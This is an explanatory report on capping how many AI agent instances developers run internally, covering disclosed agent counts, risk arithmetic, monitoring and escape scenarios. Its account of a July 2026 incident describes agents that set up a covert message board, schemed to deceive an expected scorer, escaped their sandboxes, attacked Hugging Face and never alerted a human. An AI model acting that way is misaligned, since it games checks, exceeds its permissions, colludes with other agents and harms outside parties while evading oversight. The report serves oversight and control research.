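# Capping the number of parallel AI instances in internal deployments and automated research

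## What a cap on parallel instances limits, and how many copies developers run today

A concurrency cap limits how many copies of an AI model may run at the same time, but not what those copies do. The companies that build the largest models now use thousands of copies internally to write code, launch experiments, watch training runs and help build the next model. The two main reasons to cap this internal use are that a cap could limit the harm many copies might do together and that it could keep automated research at a pace people can follow. No developer appears to have published such a cap.

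A "copy" of a language model here means an instance, which is one running session working on its own task. The trained model itself is a very large file of numbers, called weights. To run it, a developer loads the weights onto a group of chips and feeds in text, and the chips repeatedly compute the next piece of text. Every session uses the same weights but has its own context, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier output it works from. Two instances can therefore debug different programs without seeing each other's work, unless they exchange messages or write to the same files. Starting another instance takes no new training and usually no second copy of the weights, since one group of chips can serve many sessions at once. A company with enough free chips can start ten thousand instances much faster than it could hire ten thousand engineers.

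An agent is an instance that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running code or searching files. Agents can also start other agents, called subagents. An agent investigating why a training run crashed might start five subagents, each to read a different set of logs, and wait for their reports. Each subagent has its own context and may start further subagents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes agents handing hours of work to other agents as the company's current way of working. The number of people working is therefore a poor guide to the number of instances a cap would count, because one person's request can start dozens.

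*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. For a cap, it is more useful to widen this slightly to any use of a model inside the company that built it, before or after public release. An instance of a publicly sold model that is rewriting the developer's own training code then counts toward the internal total as much as an instance of an unreleased model does. Instances that serve customers do not count.

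Much of this internal use is automated AI research, meaning AI research and development that models carry out, with or without human direction. In the same piece, Anthropic describes an April 2026 experiment in which a group of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran tests and shared findings with others working in parallel. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's ceiling in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the result is some way from AI that sets its own research agenda. It does show that parallel copies can give a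 developer several hundred hours of work in much less calendar time.

### The disclosed numbers

Anthropic's figure is the only direct count of running agents. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published on 17 September 2026, put the number of agents doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at around 30,000 at any given time, as of August, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Mint gave the same figure, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gave "over 30,000". A concurrency cap would limit this quantity, the number of agents running at once. If the number held day and night, it would come to 30,000 agent-days (one agent running for one day) every day.

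OpenAI has disclosed agent runtime and inference spending instead. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, total agent runtime in the research organization was below total human labor before June 2026. By mid-August, the organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours, a third of an agent-day. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices (what outside customers pay to run the model), and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. A growing share of researchers were running four or more agents at once, counting subagents, at their daily peak.

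These figures were out of date within weeks. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median had reached $2,400 a day in October and the 90th percentile $23,000. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September values in between.

| Agent use per researcher per day, at API prices | Mid-August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
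|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Spending is a loose proxy for the number of copies, because it also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model or when each agent produces more text. Agent time is a better proxy, but the available figures use different units. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the May level. The August figure was 3.1 per human workday, or about 2.2 per calendar day on a five-day week. Agent time per researcher therefore grew roughly two and a half times between mid-August and October, rather than the 1.8 times obtained by comparing the unconverted figures.

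By the same conversion, if 5.7 is a mean, each researcher's agents do 46 hours of work per 24-hour day, which is an average of about 1.9 agents running at any moment. Peak use is far higher. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI does not give the size of its research organization alongside these figures, so they cannot be converted into a total to compare with Anthropic's 30,000.

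*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. This ratio is not comparable to OpenAI's 3.1 because it covers staff across the company, not only in research, and excludes agents that run autonomously.

### What the numbers leave out

Anthropic's count covers only its most used internal platform, and no public information indicates how many agents run on the others. OpenAI notes that its metrics cover most but not all use of coding agents. They include only the research organization, though they count infrastructure builders and managers as researchers. The rest of the company uses agents too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, reported near-universal use in June but pointed out that every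 metric came from OpenAI itself. Nearly all the numbers above were also reported by the developers themselves.

Training is probably the larger omission. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights towards the attempts that scored well. To produce these attempts, the developer runs very many instances in parallel, which may have tools and run code like other agents. Safety tests also run instances in bulk. A tally of the coding agents that researchers use would normally miss both groups, and they are not harmless. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents launched an autonomous cyberattack on the company Hugging Face from a testing environment in July 2026. A developer could report a modest number of coding agents and stay under a cap on them while a training run used many times as many instances.

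Idle sessions, by contrast, can make a count of instances overstate the work being done. Press accounts of Anthropic's employment study disagree about how much time agents spend idle. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of session *delays* come from agents waiting for humans, a much weaker claim because the delays might take up little of the session. If Business Today is right, five open interactive sessions do about as much work as one that never pauses. It is unclear whether Anthropic's 30,000 includes agents that are waiting for a reply. OpenAI's unit is eight hours of continuous work, so it presumably excludes waiting time. An idle session still matters for a cap because it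 keeps its context and access and can resume as soon as somebody answers.

Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published comparable figures, although OpenAI wrote in November that several other organizations had recently contributed to measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) instead estimates how many agents the hardware could run. It uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to calculate how many chips can be made. It concludes that two more years of chip production would be enough to run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. That capacity is for the whole industry, and most of it would presumably serve customers. Delays in building data centers could also push it back. Even so, a shortage of chips is unlikely to keep the number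 of agents developers run internally near its present level for long.

### The two reasons for a cap

The first reason is harm. Stix and colleagues are most concerned with scheming systems, which covertly and strategically pursue goals their developer did not intend. If such a system were put to work on AI research, it could gather access and resources without anyone noticing, and more instances would give it more capacity to do so. Ordinary errors also add up. Anthropic runs every action by agents on its platform through an automated monitor before it takes effect. Raj reports that in August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 out of more than a billion, though the blocked actions were not necessarily dangerous. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, of which about 50 reach a human.

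The second reason is pace. Anthropic cautions that AI that helps build more capable AI could make it harder for humans to understand or control the resulting systems. Its employees already struggle to keep up. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In September 2026, Ghaffary reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both urged a slower pace of development but disagreed on how to achieve it. Limiting the number of agents is one possible way, but a uniform cap would also slow safety research, which OpenAI argues automated researchers can do too. In a sample week in July, safety accounted for about 12% of the compute Anthropic used for AI-driven research, compared with 6% of the compute it used for all AI research and development.

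A developer that wants to rely on a cap has to fit it into an argument. In safety engineering, this is usually a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In an invented example, a developer claims that a person looks at every serious alert about its agents within a week. Its monitor raises one serious alert a week for every 200 agents running, and its staff can investigate 50 alerts a week, so the claim holds for up to 10,000 agents. At 30,000 agents, there would be 150 alerts a week, and 100 of them would go unread. The argument therefore depends on the premise that no more than 10,000 agents run at once. A premise that the AI has no more than a stated number of copies or amount of compute or money is called a bounded-resource assumption. An enforced cap would make the premise true, but if an agent can start further copies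 on a system that the cap does not cover, the premise fails and the claim loses its support.

### Three limits that are easy to confuse with a cap

A cap on simultaneous instances does not limit total work. Ten thousand agents running for thirty days and 300,000 agents running for one day both come to 300,000 agent-days, but a cap of 10,000 forbids only the second. Based on OpenAI's figures, a limit of three agents per researcher would cut into the peaks of at least two-thirds of its research staff. Yet three agents running around the clock make nine agent-workdays a day, well above the October average of 5.7. If the jobs could wait until the evening, OpenAI might get through as much agent work as before. A cap at that level may be acceptable to a developer worried about a sudden swarm of agents overwhelming its reviewers, but it would do very little for one that wants to slow research down.

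Permissions are also separate from a cap on instances. They determine what each instance may do, such as use the open internet, access the model's weights or launch a training run. One agent with the credentials to copy the weights could do more damage than thousands in sealed containers. Like permissions, Anthropic's monitor doesn't depend on the number of agents, since it checks each action the same way whether one is running or 30,000.

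A limit on training compute restricts the development of new models but not the use of existing ones. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. That same summer, its researchers' use of agents rose from less than the total of human labor to three times that total. Limits on training and caps on instances overlap because reinforcement learning itself runs large numbers of instances. Pausing that training removes those instances from the total running, and a cap that counted them would also restrict training.

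## Deciding which risks grow with the total number of copies

Before capping the number of agents it runs, a developer needs to know which harms would become rarer or smaller with fewer agents. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) write that agents doing AI research might falsify the results of safety experiments, copy their own software onto the internet, or use the company's computing power for unapproved research. The number of copies matters much more for some of these harms than for others. One agent could copy its software onto the internet, but a large secret research program would need many agents.

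For the purpose of a cap, it helps to sort harms into four kinds:

- Harms that one copy can do alone, such as sending the weights to an outside server.
- Harms that add up, such as thousands of small bugs in the company's code.
- Harms that need many copies at once, such as flooding a security team with more incidents than it can handle.
- Failures that all copies share, because the same flaw in the weights or instructions affects every one of them.

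These kinds of risk overlap. For example, a shared flaw might lead every copy to try to steal the weights, and only one would need to succeed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treats faster research as a separate risk, which is less directly related to the number of copies.

### If copies fail independently

Suppose that each agent-day carries the same probability $p$ of some harm, and that a failure on one agent-day makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through one agent-day safely is $1-p$. The chance of getting through $N$ of them safely is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one failure is

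$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is one in a million. Running 30,000 agents for 30 days gives 900,000 agent-days and a 59% chance of at least one failure. Running 3,000 agents for the same period gives 90,000 agent-days and a chance of about 9%. A risk that looks negligible for each agent can therefore become unacceptable for the company. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) asks whether the total risk from many agents running on one model can exceed what a bank tolerates, even if each agent looks acceptable by itself.

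The cap in this example cuts the number of agents by a factor of ten but the chance of at least one failure in a month by a factor of only about seven, because at 30,000 agents some months would have two or three failures and the formula counts each of those months once. The expected number of failures, $Np$, does fall tenfold, from 0.9 to 0.09. For a much rarer harm, at one in a hundred million per agent-day, the chance of a failure also falls almost tenfold, from 0.9% to 0.09%. For a more common harm, at one in ten thousand, the cap barely changes that chance, since the developer should expect 90 failures a month without the cap and nine with it, making at least one practically certain either way.

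$N$ should include only the agent-days on which the harm is possible. If the harm is theft of the weights and only 50 of the 30,000 agents can reach them, $N$ is 1,500 agent-days a month and the chance of a theft is about 0.15%, compared with 9% if the whole workforce were capped at 3,000 and all of them had access. Restricting access also leaves the other 29,950 agents free to work.

For harms that add up, the expected total is $Np$ multiplied by the average damage per failure. A tenth as many agents would introduce about a tenth as many bugs, but they would also do about a tenth of the work. A developer that accepts a certain number of bugs per useful code change therefore gains little from a cap. The case for a cap is stronger when damage grows faster than the work. For example, once human reviewers are investigating as many alerts as they can, each additional agent adds alerts that nobody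 reads.

### If copies fail together

Copies of one model have the same weights and often similar instructions, so it is doubtful that they act independently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the outputs of parallel copies need not be independent and that deployments sharing a model, data or infrastructure may share vulnerabilities.

At the opposite extreme, on any given day either every copy fails or none does. If the probability of failure is still one in a million for each agent-day, the chance of a failure during the month depends only on the number of days.

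| Over 30 days, with $p$ at one in a million | 30,000 agents | 3,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure, independent copies | 59% | 9% |
| Chance of at least one failure, copies that fail together | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Copies failing at once, if they fail together | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Expected number of failures, either way | 0.9 | 0.09 |

When copies fail together, a bad month is much less likely but much worse. The cap doesn't change how likely a bad month is, but it means that 3,000 copies fail instead of 30,000. That reduces the damage if each copy deletes files, but not if all the damage comes from a single theft of the model's weights.

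The 0.003% should not reassure anyone, since it comes from assuming that a shared failure is as rare as an isolated one. A more realistic model has two parts. Let $q$ be the probability that the model has a dangerous flaw at all, and $r$ the probability that a flawed copy shows it on a given agent-day. The chance of at least one failure is then

$$q\left(1-(1-r)^N\right).$$

With $q$ at 5% and $r$ at one in a thousand, running either 3,000 or 30,000 agents for a month gives a 5% chance of failure, because if the flaw exists, some copy will almost certainly show it. To halve the chance to 2.5%, the developer would have to cut the number of agents to about 23. Better testing that halved $q$ would also bring the chance down to 2.5%, with all 30,000 agents still running.

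Insurers have reason to distinguish between the causes of shared failures because they fear many claims arriving together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) separates a single point of failure, a correlation (in which the same outside trigger causes losses across separate deployments) and a systemic risk that arises from interactions between agents. Inside an AI company, a single point of failure might be the one monitor that checks every agent. A correlated failure might start with a malicious instruction hidden in a popular software package that thousands of agents read at about the same time. Running fewer agents would reduce the number exposed to either failure, but not the chance that the monitor breaks or that the package contains the instruction.

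There is little evidence on how strongly failures are correlated across real copies. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study by McDonnell and colleagues of a system of three agents that sort cases by urgency. Joint errors occurred 3.53 times as often as they would have if the agents had failed independently, and 57.2% of errors occurred when the agents agreed. Asking a second agent to confirm the first one's answer would therefore miss many mistakes. But results from three agents sorting cases are weak evidence about 30,000 agents writing training code, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence for correlated failures in deployed systems as limited. For now, a developer would do well to estimate its risk both with independent failures and with correlated ones, because a cap that looks good only if failures are independent is a weak safeguard.

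### Fewer at once, or fewer in total

A concurrency cap does not limit total work, so 3,000 agents can still supply the full 900,000 agent-days by running for 300 days instead of 30. The chance of at least one independent failure over the whole job is still 59%, but it is spread over the longer period.

That delay helps if people use it to find and fix faults. Suppose a fault causes serious harm on average once in a million agent-days and produces a harmless warning sign once in 90,000. Staff need two weeks from the first sign to find the cause and fully repair it. With 30,000 agents running, the sign appears after about three days, and the agents work another 420,000 agent-days during the repair. With 3,000 agents, it appears after about 30 days, and they work only 42,000 more during the repair. The total before the fix is 510,000 agent-days in the first case and 132,000 in the second, so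 the chance of serious harm is about 40% with 30,000 agents and 12% with 3,000.

The cap has no benefit before the warning sign appears, because finding it takes 90,000 agent-days at either speed. All of the benefit comes during the repair, which takes people two weeks however many agents are running. A developer could get most of that benefit by letting the agents run at full speed and pausing them at the first sign, but somebody would have to recognize the sign and be willing to stop 30,000 agents because of it. A standing cap works even if the first sign goes unnoticed for a month, although it slows work even when nothing is wrong.

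### What a block rate can and cannot measure

In August 2026, Anthropic's online monitor blocked one agent decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total and 700 a day. These figures are the closest thing to public data on how often something goes wrong per unit of agent activity. If roughly 30,000 agents ran throughout the month and made most of the decisions, there was about one block for every 44 agent-days.

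Using this rate as $p$ in the formula would be a mistake. Anthropic offers the figures as a measure of its ability to oversee agents and intervene in what they do, and the blocked actions did not happen. Some of them would have been harmless, because any monitor strict enough to be useful will stop some ordinary work. One agent that retries a forbidden command ten times may also account for ten blocks. Any damage would have come from actions that the monitor let through, which the count doesn't include.

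Estimating harms from the number of blocked actions requires knowing what share of them were dangerous and what share of all dangerous actions the monitor catches. If 1% of the 21,000 blocked actions were dangerous, the monitor stopped 210 dangerous actions in August. About two more got through if it catches 99% of such actions, and about 23 if it catches 90%. Both catch rates are invented, and the published totals are consistent with either. Running a tenth as many agents would cut the number that get through to about a tenth, provided the remaining agents did the same mix of work. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would reduce it by about as much.

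The figures for the later stages of review are no easier to interpret. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the offline monitor, which examines activity afterwards, flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. Mint puts the weekly total at roughly 100,000 flags, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The 50 cases that reach a person are therefore about one transcript in one to two million, and they are the ones ranked highest in priority. If staff pick the 50 worst each week because that is as many as they can read, the number would stay at 50 whether the company ran 3,000 agents or 300,000.

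### Estimating the worst case from a small test

The calculations so far use the same probability of harm for every agent-day. Real tasks vary, and a few unusual ones may carry much of the danger. Suppose that one agent-day in 100,000 puts an agent in a situation where it does serious harm 10% of the time, and that every other agent-day is safe. The average risk per agent-day is still one in a million, and 30,000 agents running for a month still have a 59% chance of at least one failure. But a test of 1,000 agent-days has only a 1% chance of including the dangerous situation. The developer would probably see no failures in the test and then encounter the situation about nine times in the first month.

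Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate this kind of hidden risk. They worked with queries, meaning single prompts to a model, and not with agents. For each query they measured an *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. A query that produces a bad answer once in 10,000 tries will almost always look safe if a tester tries it once, but its elicitation probability shows that it is riskier than one that never does. For $n$ queries with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the chance of at least one bad answer is

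$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which is the formula for independent failures with a separate probability for each query.

To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues took the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test set and converted each probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. They then fitted a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that scored higher. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest probability in a much larger set. The line implies that $-\log p$ for the riskiest query shrinks as a power of the number of queries. If it halved with every tenfold increase in queries, a highest probability of one in 100 million among 100 queries would become one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries, one in 100 among 10,000, and one in ten among 100,000. The first 100 queries would look safe, but the trend in their highest scores would predict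 this increase.

To test the method, the researchers generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst of up to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler statistical method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The researchers also used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one bad answer among up to 500,000. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. This overall chance could be high even when no single query was especially risky.

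A second experiment is closer to the concerns about internal agents. Jones and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a job, along with multiple-choice questions about whether an AI should seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The same model then answered the questions under the different prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice on a written question may not match what it does with real tools.

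These results support the view that a larger deployment will run into worse behavior than a small test did, and that the increase is partly predictable. They are not precise enough to set a cap. If $p$ is estimated at one in a million but could be 20 times lower or higher, the chance of at least one failure in 900,000 agent-days is anywhere from about 4% to nearly 100%. That uncertainty is larger than the effect of a cap that cuts the number of copies tenfold. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, while a billion agent decisions a month is a million times larger than a test of 1,000. They also relied on test queries and real ones coming from the same source, which stops being true when agents get new tools or new kinds of work. And repeating a query hundreds of times takes little time and compute compared with repeating an agent task that takes hours.

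Jones and colleagues also suggest applying the method to a live deployment, tracking the highest probability seen so far and forecasting how much longer the system can run at low risk. This use seems more promising for internal agents, because the data would come from their actual work and the developer could update the forecast before adding more copies.

### Can numbers alone make a system dangerous?

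*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems could threaten humanity without being far more intelligent than people, contrary to a common assumption. Karnofsky supposes that the systems are about as capable as a skilled person working remotely and that they coordinate against humanity. He leaves why they would do so for other essays.

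Training a model takes far more computation than running it, and Karnofsky uses this difference to estimate how many copies there could be. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes $10^{30}$ operations and running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run the model for $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained it could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky thinks a hostile population of this size, with ordinary human skills, would already be a threat to civilization. He expects it could find somewhere safe from being switched off, for instance by recruiting people to rent servers for it.

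The figures rest on one set of assumptions about a future system and are about 10,000 times larger than Anthropic's 30,000 agents. Hardware is less of an obstacle than that gap suggests, since Li and Bye (2026) estimate tens to hundreds of millions of agents for the whole industry, which reaches the same range. For a company's internal agents today, the argument's weaker premise is that the copies coordinate. Thousands of copies working on separate tasks don't automatically act together, and they may be bad at it when they try. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls the number of copies an inadequate measure of what they can do, partly because useful work also requires local information, specialized tools and permissions. Still, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved many agents, so coordinated harm is no longer purely hypothetical.

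Karnofsky also thinks that a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs would not be safe. A single copy that broke into enough servers could run more copies on them and use those copies to earn money for still more. Having few other AIs competing for the hardware might even help it. A developer's internal cap therefore protects against a large coordinated population only as long as no copy escapes, and preventing the first escape depends on security and permissions.

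### The case for judging one copy at a time

People who doubt the value of a cap can argue that what an internal agent can reach matters most. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note that models used for automated research need extensive access to code, training infrastructure and computing power, and that this access increases the damage they could do. They analyze the risk in terms of means (whether the model is capable of the harm), motive (whether it is inclined to do it) and opportunity (whether its permissions and the company's monitoring would let it). Their main indicators for AI misbehavior include capability tests, records of past misbehavior and security testing, but not the number of copies running.

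A single well-placed copy may also be enough to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues describe agents that could corrupt the data used to train the next model, or that could fail to report what they find when judging other AI systems. An agent that slips a hidden goal into a successor's training data affects every copy of that successor, however many other agents were running at the time. A developer worried about this would do better to protect the training data than to run fewer agents elsewhere.

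The last part of the case is about testing. A company that hires 30,000 different engineers cannot examine each of them closely. But 30,000 copies of a model all have the same weights, so the company can spend months testing one model and apply the result to every copy. If the tests show that the model is trustworthy with certain permissions, additional copies seem to need no separate approval.

That is a real advantage, but it is easy to overstate. The copies share weights but face different situations, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that problems arise in the rare ones. A clean test of 1,000 agent-days is therefore much better evidence about the next 1,000 than about the next million. Identical weights also mean that any flaw the tests miss is in every copy, whereas a company can hope that 30,000 different engineers will not all have the same blind spot.

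For harms that one copy can do alone, the per-instance view is mostly right. Cutting the number of agents with access to the weights from 30,000 to 50 reduces the risk more than a tenfold cut in the total number of agents, and sacrifices much less work. The only number that matters for these harms is how many agents have the access, which is a good reason to cap that group specifically.

For harms that add up, halving $p$ reduces the expected total as much as halving $N$ does, and it lets the developer keep all of its agents. A cap is still useful when nobody knows how to reduce $p$, or when the bottleneck is a fixed number of people reading alerts. For shared failures, testing and repair matter far more than the number of copies, unless the damage grows with each affected copy. In that case a cap reduces the loss without making the failure less likely, just as a limit on lending to one borrower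 reduces what a bank loses if that borrower defaults.

The per-instance view is weakest on harms that need many copies at once. Each copy's actions might look harmless in isolation, so testing one copy or checking one action could miss the problem. Mint reports that Anthropic designed its monitoring partly to catch behavior that develops gradually across several agents, which would be unnecessary if checking each action were enough. A concurrency cap is most effective against these harms. Suppose an attack takes 100 cooperating copies and each copy independently has a 0.5% chance of joining. With 30,000 copies running, about 150 would join, and the attack would almost certainly have enough. With 3,000, about 15 would join, and reaching 100 would be practically impossible. This depends heavily on the copies deciding independently. If a flaw in the weights leads every copy to join, 3,000 copies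 are 30 times as many as the attack needs, and only a cap below 100 would stop it.

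## What happens when many copies interact

Copies that can see each other's work influence each other's decisions. In July 2026, more than 90% of the OpenAI agents active on a message board they had built themselves joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is the best public evidence on whether copies are more dangerous together than apart, though it is stronger evidence about the effect of contact between copies than about how many are running.

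### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

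The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To solve each task, an agent must use the flaw to obtain a hidden string. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of these agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

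All the agents used the same internal service to download software packages. Some agents stuck on impossible tasks noticed traces of others in the service and began leaving messages there. The main message board opened late on 8 July, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents had used the board by the end of 13 July.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks. But they had concluded from the benchmark's research paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the string the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the check they expected, and that effort led to the attack.

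On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to return private data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, a different agent ran its own commands on the servers, and others spread further into the company's systems overnight. Many agents, including all the leading coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. About 700 agents had taken part.

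Accounts of the agents' motive differ. In July, Fortune reported that they were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR, however, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents. The system labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so many had both motives. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

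The agents' motive affects how much their number matters. The answer to one task helps only the agents assigned that task, but a way to fool the scorer would help every agent on the board, so it is more useful to a larger group.

### How participation spread

About 20% of the agents on the board were working on the attack when one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation rose within hours. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began quickly joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. Agents that found the board during the attack also joined very quickly.

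Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead after reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 100 agents whose reasoning METR sorted, 25 were following an assignment from another agent and 21 mentioned helping their peers. While it was active, one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board.

Agents occasionally restrained one another. One asked on the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. But METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, and it found no agent that tried to alert a human.

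Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read them. METR caught several of the instances' errors and expects it missed others. The broad pattern in the findings is probably sound, since the board's own messages show the same surge of activity, but the exact shares are less certain.

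### Fewer agents, or the same number kept apart

It isn't clear that the attack needed 700 agents. One agent found both the credentials and the first way in, and another took the next major step. The mistaken belief about the scorer appeared on the message board in its first hours, when fewer than 100 agents were posting. A cap of 100 agents, with the same message board, might not have prevented any of this.

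Still, a larger group was more likely to include the few agents that made the breakthroughs. It also had more volunteers for experiments that were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. Coordinators had agents recruit others that were close to the end of their budgets to run these experiments. One recruiter argued that the result "saves hundreds", which would have been a weaker argument with only a few dozen agents to save.

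Fewer agents would presumably have worked more slowly, giving staff more time to intervene, but this would have helped only if somebody had responded. OpenAI already had about two months to do so. Agents posted their first message in the package service on 12 May, and an internal team saw an agent using a board around 26 May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

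A cap might even have hidden one of the signs. On 4 July, heavy agent traffic crashed the package service, and the resulting investigation revealed that agents had gained administrator control of it. A smaller group of agents might have kept that control without causing a crash.

Another risk is that a developer would compensate for a lower cap by giving each agent more time. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. A hundred agents running for ten days could therefore be worse in this respect than a thousand running for one day.

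The group can be compared with the same tens of thousands of agents working with no way to communicate. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some experiments were impossible for a lone agent because they produced information only after the agent had submitted its task and stopped running, so another agent had to use it.

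Separating the agents would not have made them harmless. According to OpenAI, two agents independently gained control of the machines hosting their sandboxes on 9 July, and one of them then reached the internet. Agents were already using the board heavily by then, so this is imperfect evidence about agents with no contact. Still, it suggests that without a board there might have been scattered break-ins instead of one large campaign.

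A single incident can't settle either possibility. Agents that used the board are hard to compare with the many that never found it, because nearly all of METR's transcripts came from a search for agents that had used it. The agents that used it also tended to have impossible tasks, which gave them more reason to cheat. A proper test would run the same tasks with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, with and without a shared service. The incident shows that contact spread both the methods and the willingness to use them, but not how many agents that takes or whether there is any threshold at all.

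### An experiment on group size

In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), of Harvard and NTT Research, varied the size of a group of agents under controlled conditions. A program picks a country's flag and shows each agent only a small piece of it. The agents then exchange guesses about the country. Because the researchers know the right answer and choose what each agent sees, they can tell whether a group failed for lack of evidence or because its members misled one another.

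In the main test of group size, groups of up to 128 copies of GPT-4o tried to identify a country's flag by talking in pairs. The average share of agents that ended with the right answer was highest in groups of 16 and fell in larger groups. Small groups were more likely to agree on a wrong country, meaning that at least 85% of agents gave the same wrong answer. Large groups more often split, with at least two countries each chosen by 25% or more of the agents. In one example, four agents had too little evidence to identify the French flag, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

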